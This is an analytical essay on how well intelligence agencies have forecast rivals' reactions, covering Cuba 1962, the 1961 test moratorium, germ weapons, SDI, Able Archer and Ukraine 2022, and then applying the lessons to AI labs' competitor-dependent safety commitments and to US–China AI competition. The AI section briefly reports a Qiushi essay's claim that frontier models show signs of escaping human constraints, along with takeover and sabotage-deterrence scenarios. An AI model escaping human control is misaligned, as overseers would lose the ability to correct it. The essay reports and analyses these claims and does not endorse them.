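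These figures suggest that analysts can judge intent, but most countries never build a bomb, so someone who always answered "no" would also have been right most of the time. American agencies have tended to predict more proliferation than occurred, partly because they gave too much weight to what countries were able to build. Nuclear programmes also take years, which gives analysts time to correct their forecasts, whereas Beijing might respond to an American pause in AI development within a week.

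It is also unclear whether an intelligence forecast is more likely to be too cautious or too confident. Suppose an agency tells a lab there is a 75% chance that Chinese developers would ignore a pause by the lab. The correction that worked for the Canadian unit would raise this to 90%. Friedman's advice to officials, to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than 90%, would lower it. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before using the Canadian correction, so the lab would need to know how often this agency's 75% forecasts about Chinese decisions had come true.

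## How well have agencies predicted a rival's reaction?

No agency has published a score for its forecasts of what a rival would do after a surprise. But the American government has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts, along with officials' later disputes about them. In the six cases below, analysts had to judge how a rival would respond to a new weapon, a military exercise or an act of restraint, or whether the rival was about to surprise them. Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how forecasts fail than of how often they fail.

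### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began bringing far more military supplies to Cuba, and American agencies had to judge whether Moscow would go on to base weapons there that could strike the United States. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, dated 19 September, analysts thought that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognized that medium-range missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage", but wrote that such a move would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown.

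The first Soviet missiles reached Cuba on 8 September 1962. Eleven days later, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles there. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand scraps of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop and think, and all of them arrived after 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were mistaken.

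Without direct evidence, analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises and must have known how furious Americans were about Castro, so putting missiles in Cuba looked close to suicidal. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", Kent wrote, and he argued that no method could reliably predict when a rival was about to make one.

He was also somewhat comforted that his analysts had correctly judged how Washington would react to the missiles, while Khrushchev had not. But Khrushchev acted on his own beliefs about Washington, right or wrong, and the analysts had assumed he shared theirs.

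Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, argued in the CIA's own journal that nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood American feelings about Castro. The analysts' imagined Soviet leader was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Smith adds that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared that it would invade Cuba. He expected the missiles to be working by the time Washington found them, which would make an invasion too dangerous. The analysts had therefore understood his motive, but Kent conceded that they had not gone on to ask whether Moscow might see long-range missiles as an even better way to protect Castro.

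Kent wondered what Khrushchev's officials had told him. He suspected that Soviet leaders trusted stolen documents more than an ambassador's reading of American newspapers and speeches. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that nobody had told him about the missiles. An analyst trying to predict a leader's decision needs to know which reports reach the leader, and that information is often as secret as the decision.

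One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the missiles, and on 10 August he told a group of senior officials that he thought the Soviets would take the risk. He read the estimate's conclusions while abroad and objected in a cable of 20 September, which the State Department has published under the confusing title *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*. He argued that an offensive base in Cuba would give Moscow a "most important and effective trading position" in other disputes, so the Soviets might take an unexpected risk to get one. Five weeks later Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

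McCone had no better evidence than the analysts, so his cable weakens Kent's claim that the move was too irrational to foresee. But it doesn't show that McCone had a better method, because he deeply distrusted Moscow, and someone who always expects the worst will sometimes be right. Smith cites a scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's success.

Kent rejected two other ways of writing the estimate. Listing everything Moscow might do without choosing would not have helped anyone making plans, and if analysts had assumed the worst, leaders would eventually have stopped listening. Both objections are sound, but Kent did not consider putting a number on the risk, though he published his essay on the vagueness of words like "unlikely" the same year. A 20% chance of nuclear missiles so close to Florida would still have counted as unlikely, but stating it might have led officials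 to send a plane sooner. American planes did not photograph western Cuba, where the first sites were, between 29 August and 14 October.

The agencies also had no routine for making small revisions to their estimates. Kent's office recalled an estimate only when firm new evidence differed significantly from it, and would not normally do so to change "probably" to "almost certainly". Kent accepted that a revision in early October could have softened the wording, but doubted that it would have led anyone to act.

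### Breaking a joint pause, 1961

A year before the Cuban crisis, American officials had to predict who would end a joint pause in nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to resume.

In January 1961 the agencies considered what would happen if the United States resumed nuclear testing first, in *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (1961), which the State Department has published. They expected Moscow to denounce the tests, demand a special session of the UN General Assembly and hold back from open testing for a while to avoid spoiling its own propaganda. After that, they wrote, "the USSR would in time follow suit".

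The head of intelligence for the Joint Staff refused to endorse the estimate, calling it "one-sided, misleading, and in large measure irrelevant". He complained that his colleagues had ignored the possibility that American tests would pressure Moscow into accepting inspections. Labs and governments have the same disagreement over whether moving faster on AI would make a rival negotiate.

That argument was never settled, because the Soviet Union resumed testing first. It announced on 30 August that it would test again, and did so two days later. The January forecast was conditional on the United States moving first, so its accuracy can't be judged.

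Memos from the summer of 1961 suggest that officials were mostly worried about secret Soviet testing. Komer (1961), in *Comments on McNamara Briefing Paper on Nuclear Test Resumption*, told the White House that this was the real danger and that intelligence could neither confirm nor rule it out. Russia's official list of its tests, published in the 1990s, contains none between November 1958 and September 1961. Other advisers thought that Moscow was waiting for the United States to test first. Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, passed on the view of a former presidential science adviser that the Russians were "champing at the bit in the hope that we may test".

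A week after the announcement, the agencies offered an explanation in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing early in the year and take the blame. By July or August an American resumption looked doubtful, and a crisis over Berlin gave Moscow a political reason to look tough. The analysts dated the Soviet decision to late July and noted that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. If the analysts were right, Moscow had already decided to resume when Bundy wrote his memo.

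Analysts understood fairly well why the Soviets wanted to test. In January they had listed the technical reasons, including lighter warheads and missile defences. But they overestimated how much Moscow would mind being blamed for testing. They expected it to protect its image as the peaceful side, but it announced the tests two days before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade that was expected to condemn testing by any country.

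The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence picked up the announcement shortly before the official broadcast. That gave officials time to start drafting a statement, but Kennedy told a visitor that evening that he did not know whether the report was true.

The agencies did better once Moscow had revealed its intentions. In the September estimate they predicted that the Soviets would probably soon explode a very large bomb, perhaps larger than any they had tested. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. Analysts also expected a harsh and uncompromising line from Moscow, but on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for settling the status of Berlin.

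The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September 1961 but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The Soviet Union had prepared during the testing moratorium and gained nearly eight months in atmospheric testing, so a rival's preparations to resume matter as much as whether it is cheating.

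### Giving up germ weapons, 1969

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. By then both countries had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009).

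Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is a poor test of forecasting because it made sense to him whether or not the Soviet Union followed. His advisers thought that the weapons were of little military use and that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack anyway. Documents posted by the National Security Archive show that he also expected good publicity. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which came next, did involve a bet on Soviet behaviour, because it banned the weapons but provided no inspections.

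The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The United States suspected a breach of the treaty, but it learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

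Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had moved the work somewhere more secret. American counter-intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a retired diplomat and historian, argued in 2000 that it had used double agents to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing the work, even though the government was keeping Nixon's promise.

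The distrust was real, but Moscow might have expanded the programme if Nixon had said nothing. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how Soviet leaders had made their decisions, so Alibek's account is evidence of what scientists believed. Soviet biologists also had their own reason to expand the programme, because military money helped a field of biology that Soviet politics had crippled for decades. In the early 1970s a leading scientist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons.

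### Star Wars, 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. Officials called it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though critics nicknamed it Star Wars. Within six months the CIA had produced *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), and many similar studies followed.

*Possible Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a RAND Corporation note, reports that most analysts came to expect Moscow to try to stop, circumvent, emulate and neutralise the programme by political, military and strategic means, in a mixture that would change over time.

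All four predicted responses happened. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan kept SDI in the laboratory. Soviet engineers worked on missiles that could get through a defence and on space weapons, and in May 1987 they launched a large space weapon prototype that failed to reach orbit. But the forecast covered four responses and gave no probabilities, so it would have been hard to get wrong, and it did not help an official decide which response to prepare for.

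Later judgements were more specific. The CIA (1986) expected Soviet leaders to use arms control to preserve their past gains, and described them as determined to increase their strength relative to the United States, or at least to prevent "any significant erosion" of that strength. In *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* (1987), the CIA wrote that Moscow had little confidence it could compete directly in space-based defences over the next decade. That judgement has held up well, since the Soviet Union never deployed such a defence.

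The judgement about erosion has not held up well. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a missile treaty, and that December he signed one under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Analysts had described Soviet aims under earlier leaders accurately enough, but Gorbachev was changing those aims.

It is also hard to tell which Soviet programmes were responses to SDI. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) acknowledged that the Soviets were already pursuing many relevant projects when Reagan made his speech, so a new missile that looked like a reaction might have been planned in the 1970s.

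### Was Moscow afraid? 1983 and 1984

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise for practising the orders that would start a nuclear war. American intelligence noticed unusual Soviet military activity at the same time, including "new deployments of weapons and strike forces", according to the National Security Archive. KGB officers abroad had been looking for signs of a surprise Western attack since 1981.

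Analysts had to work out whether the activity meant that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, or that they were acting frightened to turn Western voters against new American missiles in Europe. Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether the "huffing and puffing" was propaganda.

In Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-10-84, issued on 18 May 1984, US intelligence agencies said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They attributed recent Soviet military and political activity to a mixture of propaganda, ordinary military improvements and a wish to look tough.

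In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Soviet "War Scare"*. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", as quoted by the National Security Archive. It also thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or hit back at an attack launched under cover of the exercise, and that the agencies had given the president assessments that understated the danger.

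The panel's conclusion may not be final either. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles used records from the Soviet Union's allies to argue that the war scare was largely a myth. State Department historians noted, in a volume that the National Security Archive has posted, that opinion had been divided from the beginning. Photographs taken from an aircraft settled the argument about Cuba in a day, but photographs couldn't show how afraid Soviet leaders were, and decades of declassification have not settled the question.

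The most important decision in the episode did not depend on knowing whether Moscow was bluffing or afraid. During the exercise, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the alert level in response to the Soviet activity. Leaving it unchanged carried little risk if Moscow was bluffing and may have prevented a disaster if it was afraid. The Soviet activity stopped when the exercise did.

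### Ukraine, 2022

From the autumn of 2021, American and British agencies warned that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. In early December, American officials told reporters that the plan could involve up to 175,000 troops, and they kept publishing intelligence to make a surprise attack harder. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade. Russian troops crossed the border six days later.

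France had much of the same information but drew a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of its armed forces, told Le Monde in March that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. Kent's analysts had reasoned the same way about Cuba. The French were right about the cost, as Kent had been about the American reaction, but Putin evidently saw the cost differently.

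Many American officials then made a serious mistake of their own by expecting Kyiv to fall within days. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that it might take 72 hours. The Ukrainian army held, and by early April Russian troops had left the area around the capital. In March Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

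Russia's invasion of Ukraine was probably easier to predict than the Ukrainians' resistance, because Putin's army had to assemble in the open and the agencies evidently had good secret sources. Nobody could observe beforehand how bravely the Ukrainians would fight, and many of them did not know how they would react until the tanks came.

In autumn 2022, the New York Times later reported, the CIA told Biden that the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon might rise to 50% or more if Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in the south and seemed able to retake Crimea. Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river in fairly good order that November, so the condition was never quite met and the forecast can't be scored. It still led American officials to send private warnings to Moscow and work out how they would respond if Russia used one.

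### What the cases have in common

| Case | What analysts judged | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Sept 1962 | Strategic missiles unlikely | Missiles already arriving | Wrong |
| Test moratorium, Jan 1961 | If the US tests, Moscow will follow in time | Moscow tested first | Cannot be scored |
| After the moratorium, Sept 1961 | A very large bomb soon and a harsh line on Berlin | A 50-megaton test, but Khrushchev dropped the Berlin deadline | Partly right |
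| Germ weapons, 1969 | No forecast behind the decision | Moscow signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme | Nothing to score |
| SDI, from 1983 | Moscow would try to stop, circumvent, emulate and neutralise it | It tried all four, then accepted a treaty without limits on SDI | Right but too broad |
| Able Archer, May 1984 | Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war | The 1990 review disagreed, and historians still argue | Disputed |
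| Ukraine, Feb 2022 | American and British agencies expected an invasion, French ones did not | Russia invaded | Right in Washington and London, wrong in Paris |
| Ukraine's defence, Feb 2022 | Kyiv might fall in days | Kyiv held | Wrong |

Only three of the eight rows show clearly whether an agency predicted the reaction correctly, and in one of those the result depends on the country. Nobody asked the right question about the moratorium, and the judgements about SDI were too vague to be proved wrong. For Able Archer, the answer depended on what a few people were privately thinking.

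Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, is the usual explanation for such errors, and it fits Cuba and the French forecast. It may also fit Able Archer, since Americans knew the exercise was harmless and could have assumed that Moscow knew it too. It does not fit 1961, when Americans suspected the Soviets of cheating in secret. The explanation is also easy to apply in hindsight, because any wrong forecast of a rival's choice can look like a failure to think as the rival did.

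Kent found the charge maddening because analysts already regarded seeing the world through the other side's eyes as their first rule. He had seen one intelligence service attempt this more thoroughly by setting up an imitation Kremlin staff that included real former communists. The staff soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, but Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored them.

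In three of the cases (Cuba, 1961, and Paris in 2022), people made the narrower mistake of ruling out or playing down a move because it would do the rival too much harm. The harm was real each time, but the leader still went ahead. This is a reason to be careful with arguments about AI such as "Beijing would never break an agreement, because the whole world would blame it".

Failing to predict a rival's gamble doesn't mean analysts should stop expecting rivals to avoid moves likely to harm them. If leaders take such a gamble in one crisis out of ten, an analyst who always calls it unlikely will be right about the other nine, but the miss will get the most attention.

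Rivals have sometimes read restraint as a trick. Soviet biologists did in 1969, when the United States renounced biological weapons. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on his own in August 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda and went on testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

But restraint by one side has also led to restraint by the other. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests, which put Washington under heavy political pressure, as Burr and Montford describe. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if Moscow and London would do the same. The joint moratorium began that autumn, after all three countries had hurried through some last tests. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev praised the speech,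 and Washington and Moscow signed the test-ban treaty within two months.

Part of the difference may be whether others could check. Other countries can detect a large bomb test in the atmosphere, but Moscow could not see inside every American laboratory. A rival may also decline to follow a pause it believes is real. The Reagan administration could detect most Soviet tests in 1985, but it did not stop its own because it wanted to go on testing.

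The cases give some support to the idea that agencies are better at detecting preparations than at predicting decisions that a rival has yet to make. Ukraine is the best example, and the quick recognition of the Cuban missile sites after 14 October is another. The clearest counterexample is the Soviet test programme of 1961, which workers had been preparing for months while Kennedy's advisers thought that Moscow was waiting for him to go first. Agencies can also see preparations without knowing their purpose. During Able Archer they saw much of what Soviet forces were doing but could not agree on why. In 2022 it helped that Russia was preparing on a scale that made little sense for anything except an invasion, and that agencies had secret sources on what Putin intended.

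### Is some surprise unavoidable?

These cases are weak evidence of how often agencies fail. Kent claimed that national estimates had made correct predictions in hundreds of cases, though he did not list them. His office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, or between 750 and 1,200 over the fifteen years he ran it, and the Cuban one is the only one most people have heard of. Knorr's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1964) pointed out that secrecy left scholars with very little to study. The document that had recently become public was a Senate report on the failure in Cuba.

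Successful predictions usually go unnoticed. In 1967 the CIA correctly told President Johnson that Israel would defeat its Arab neighbours within a couple of weeks, and no committee investigated why it had been right. A good warning can also look wrong if it prevents the event it predicted. If the public American warnings in 2022 had frightened Putin into calling off the invasion of Ukraine, many people would now remember them as a false alarm.

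The political scientist Richard Betts argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence about a rival's plans is nearly always ambiguous and leaders with little time interpret it according to what they already think. He held leaders responsible for more of the worst failures than analysts. He also thought that reforms mostly exchange one error for another, such as missed attacks for false alarms. In a later study of sudden attacks, he found that the victims usually had some warning but waited too long to act on it.

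Robert Jervis, another political scientist, reached a similar view after studying the 2002 American judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he agreed that the analysts had been far too certain. But he thought better analysis would only have made them less sure, not led them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam Hussein had owned such weapons, had used them and was obstructing inspectors, so the most reasonable reading of the evidence happened to be false. Elsewhere Jervis warned against assuming that people who turn out to be right have reasoned better. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he had not weighed the evidence with a more open mind than Neville Chamberlain, and much the same could be said of McCone.

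The Cuban estimate supports this. By Kent's account, analysts on 19 September 1962 had no direct evidence of missiles and a long record of Soviet caution to go on. An excellent analyst might have put the chance of missiles at 15% or 25%, and would still have thought them unlikely when the Soviets were in fact deploying them.

Agencies could easily use this argument to excuse any mistake by declaring it unavoidable. It holds much better for single forecasts than for a series of them. If an agency gives a 10% chance to each of ten reckless moves and one of them happens, it has still done its job. If five happen, its judgement is probably poor, however good the excuse for each. Kent's office could not have included its most famous mistake in such a check, because it had written "incompatible with Soviet practice" instead of giving a probability.

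Betts thought better analysis could reduce surprises but not eliminate them, so he wanted governments to choose policies that would be acceptable even if the analysis was wrong. Perroots did this in November 1983 by picking a response that was tolerable whether the Soviets were bluffing or terrified. A lab or government that has to act on a forecast of a rival's reaction can likewise check whether its plan would be tolerable if the forecast were wrong before it debates whether the probability is 30% or 50%.

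## What can outsiders learn about an AI rival's intentions?

A lab trying to predict how its competitors would respond to a pause usually has only what they publish and what outsiders can count, whereas Kennedy's analysts had informants in Cuba and photographs from spy planes during the missile crisis. Some of the published material is unusually direct, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described how a competitor's behaviour could change their own safety rules.

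### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, so the clause may change.

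Anthropic included a similar clause in a footnote to its policy that took effect in May 2025. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge how risky AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

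Anthropic's promise to pause had allowed an exception if a competitor was careless, but in February 2026 the company withdrew the promise itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts the promise's history. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July lists measures that the company plans to take whatever others do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 2 December the company still listed this version as the latest.

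Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress by automating research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in what may be the most likely case, where several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards.

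Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats competitors as one factor in ordinary decisions about releasing a model. Google reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It applies this reasoning to models that people could misuse, for example to build weapons, but not to the release of models that can automate AI research. It may also judge its protection against theft adequate if others protect similar models to the same degree. The April 2026 version was Google's third revision in 14 months and the only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A competitor that followed only Google's announcements would have missed it.

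No developer publicly loosened a safeguard under one of these clauses in 2026. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI made no such change than that Google didn't, because OpenAI promised to announce any change, while Google can take careless competitors into account without telling anyone.

Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety restrictions came closest to revealing a rival's intentions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic said the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

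Anthropic continued to pause work after the rewrite, which outsiders could have read as a sign that it would stop. In the summer it halted some training after its own accidents, although neither of its new promises required this. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the release of its latest model by six weeks to improve safeguards against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and will experiment with waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors.

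The November delay applied to release and internal use. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was still "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed an obligation, which is different from deciding to race. The obligation was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Competitors can learn from such clauses which commitments a company wants to be able to justify dropping, but much less about whether it will drop them.

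### Who published it, and under whose name?

Specialists on China assess how authoritative a text is before interpreting it. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, 2013) examines how Beijing signalled before it used force and ranks official statements by authority. A formal statement in the government's name outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's answer to a journalist. The Communist Party's newspapers and journals have a similar ranking.

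The foreign ministry's September complaint about "fearmongering" was a spokesperson's answer, so it ranked low in authority. Comments from researchers interviewed by the Global Times ranked even lower.

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

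Sheehan's point depends on both the essay's language and its publication in Qiushi. A Chinese government framework had already discussed losing control of AI in 2025, and individual Chinese scientists had gone further. Party officials read Qiushi partly to learn which ideas are acceptable, so the essay probably makes the subject easier to raise in a meeting. But a Qiushi article's authority depends greatly on who wrote it. An article under Xi's name can set policy, while one by an outside scholar may show only that the editors found the argument acceptable.

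The essay and the ministries' replies contradict each other less than they seem to. The ministries rejected Amodei's terms, while the essay was about global governance, in which Beijing wants a larger role. An official could believe that AI might escape human control and still see Amodei's plan as a trap.

The essay justifies a modest change in a forecast. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that Beijing would accept limits on training after a serious accident, and thinks such an essay is twice as likely to appear when the leadership is open to limits as when it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 18%. A much larger increase would be hard to defend, because a government that only wanted more say over the rules would also have reason to publish the essay.

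A warning from a senior Chinese official does not guarantee that Beijing will act. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. But in October 1950 Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials dismissed the warning, partly because they distrusted the ambassador, and Chinese troops entered Korea within three weeks.

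### Counting chips and measuring the gap

Outsiders can observe a rival's capability more easily than its intentions. A large data centre needs land, power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and its power supply limits how many chips it can run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them.

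China's chips are harder to count. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Photographs also can't show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

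Researchers can test released models directly. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cyber capabilities.

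Much of the difference probably comes from what each measured. Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which cover many kinds of task, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. Developers can train a model to do well on popular general tests, and American labs block many hacking requests, which may make hacking skills harder to copy by distillation. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, and one strong release in that time can shorten the gap considerably.

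Comparisons of public models also leave out the time a lab keeps a model private before release. According to Amodei, Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). A competitor that matched such a model three months after its public release would be about seven months behind Anthropic. Chinese developers may also be holding models back, which would make the true gap smaller.

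Delays can also create a false trend. If the model Anthropic is holding back would have been the best available, Chinese models will seem to catch up by as much as six weeks, even if their developers have not sped up. An analyst who saw the gap shrink in January could wrongly conclude that Chinese developers were racing, when the gap had shrunk because an American company was being cautious.

### What stays hidden

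Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares, is now one of the best public sources on its unreleased work. American law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a prospectus may contain admissions that a press release would leave out. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

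Anthropic uses the same threshold to define "highly capable" models, so its promises about competitors may soon apply, if they do not already. Outsiders cannot tell whether they apply, because the filing does not identify the future models or give dates, and both promises depend on Anthropic's private view of what OpenAI, Google and others are about to build.

Outside evaluators see more but cannot share much of it. METR had access to Anthropic's private data and thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR calculated that the private figures implied progress was 1.97 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still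 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the material could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes Anthropic's warnings harder to believe. A competitor that suspects Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to slow everyone else down can read the conclusion but cannot check the evidence behind it.

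Governments' private talks with labs are also well hidden. The public learned from a newspaper that the National Security Agency had asked for a pause in cryptography research.

Anthropic has also left some decisions open. Amodei has said the company could extend its release delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

### Would China notice a breakthrough in time?

Beijing has the same difficulty judging American labs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it be the only one to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. That deterrent works only if each power can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence.

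Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to think China would notice if AI began improving itself rapidly in an American lab. China has capable spies and a strong motive to use them, and American labs are probably not secure enough to keep them out. Even rapid self-improvement would probably take months or years, long enough for an attentive government to spot the trend.

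Delaney also gives several counterpoints. Influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could be watching the wrong technology. A breakthrough in algorithms could produce a sudden jump, though this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. And it is easier for spies to report what a lab has built than for anyone to predict how that technology will affect the balance of power.

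Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Multiplying this by a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down, gives about 25% for the whole sequence.

The Qiushi essay weakens the first counterpoint a little. Delaney thought the Chinese establishment might struggle to take such futuristic ideas seriously, but a leading Party journal has now printed one. Anthropic's prospectus points the other way, because if a company with all its own data recognized an acceleration only afterwards, a foreign intelligence service could easily miss one too.

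The gap is usually measured by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which would also make an acceleration look smaller than it was. Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind an American lab and keeps its old pace while the lab doubles its own. After six months, the lab has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The Chinese developer appears to be only four and a half months behind, because that is how long ago the lab passed the developer's current level.

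| Months after the lab speeds up | Real distance, in months of progress at the old pace | Gap as usually measured, in months |
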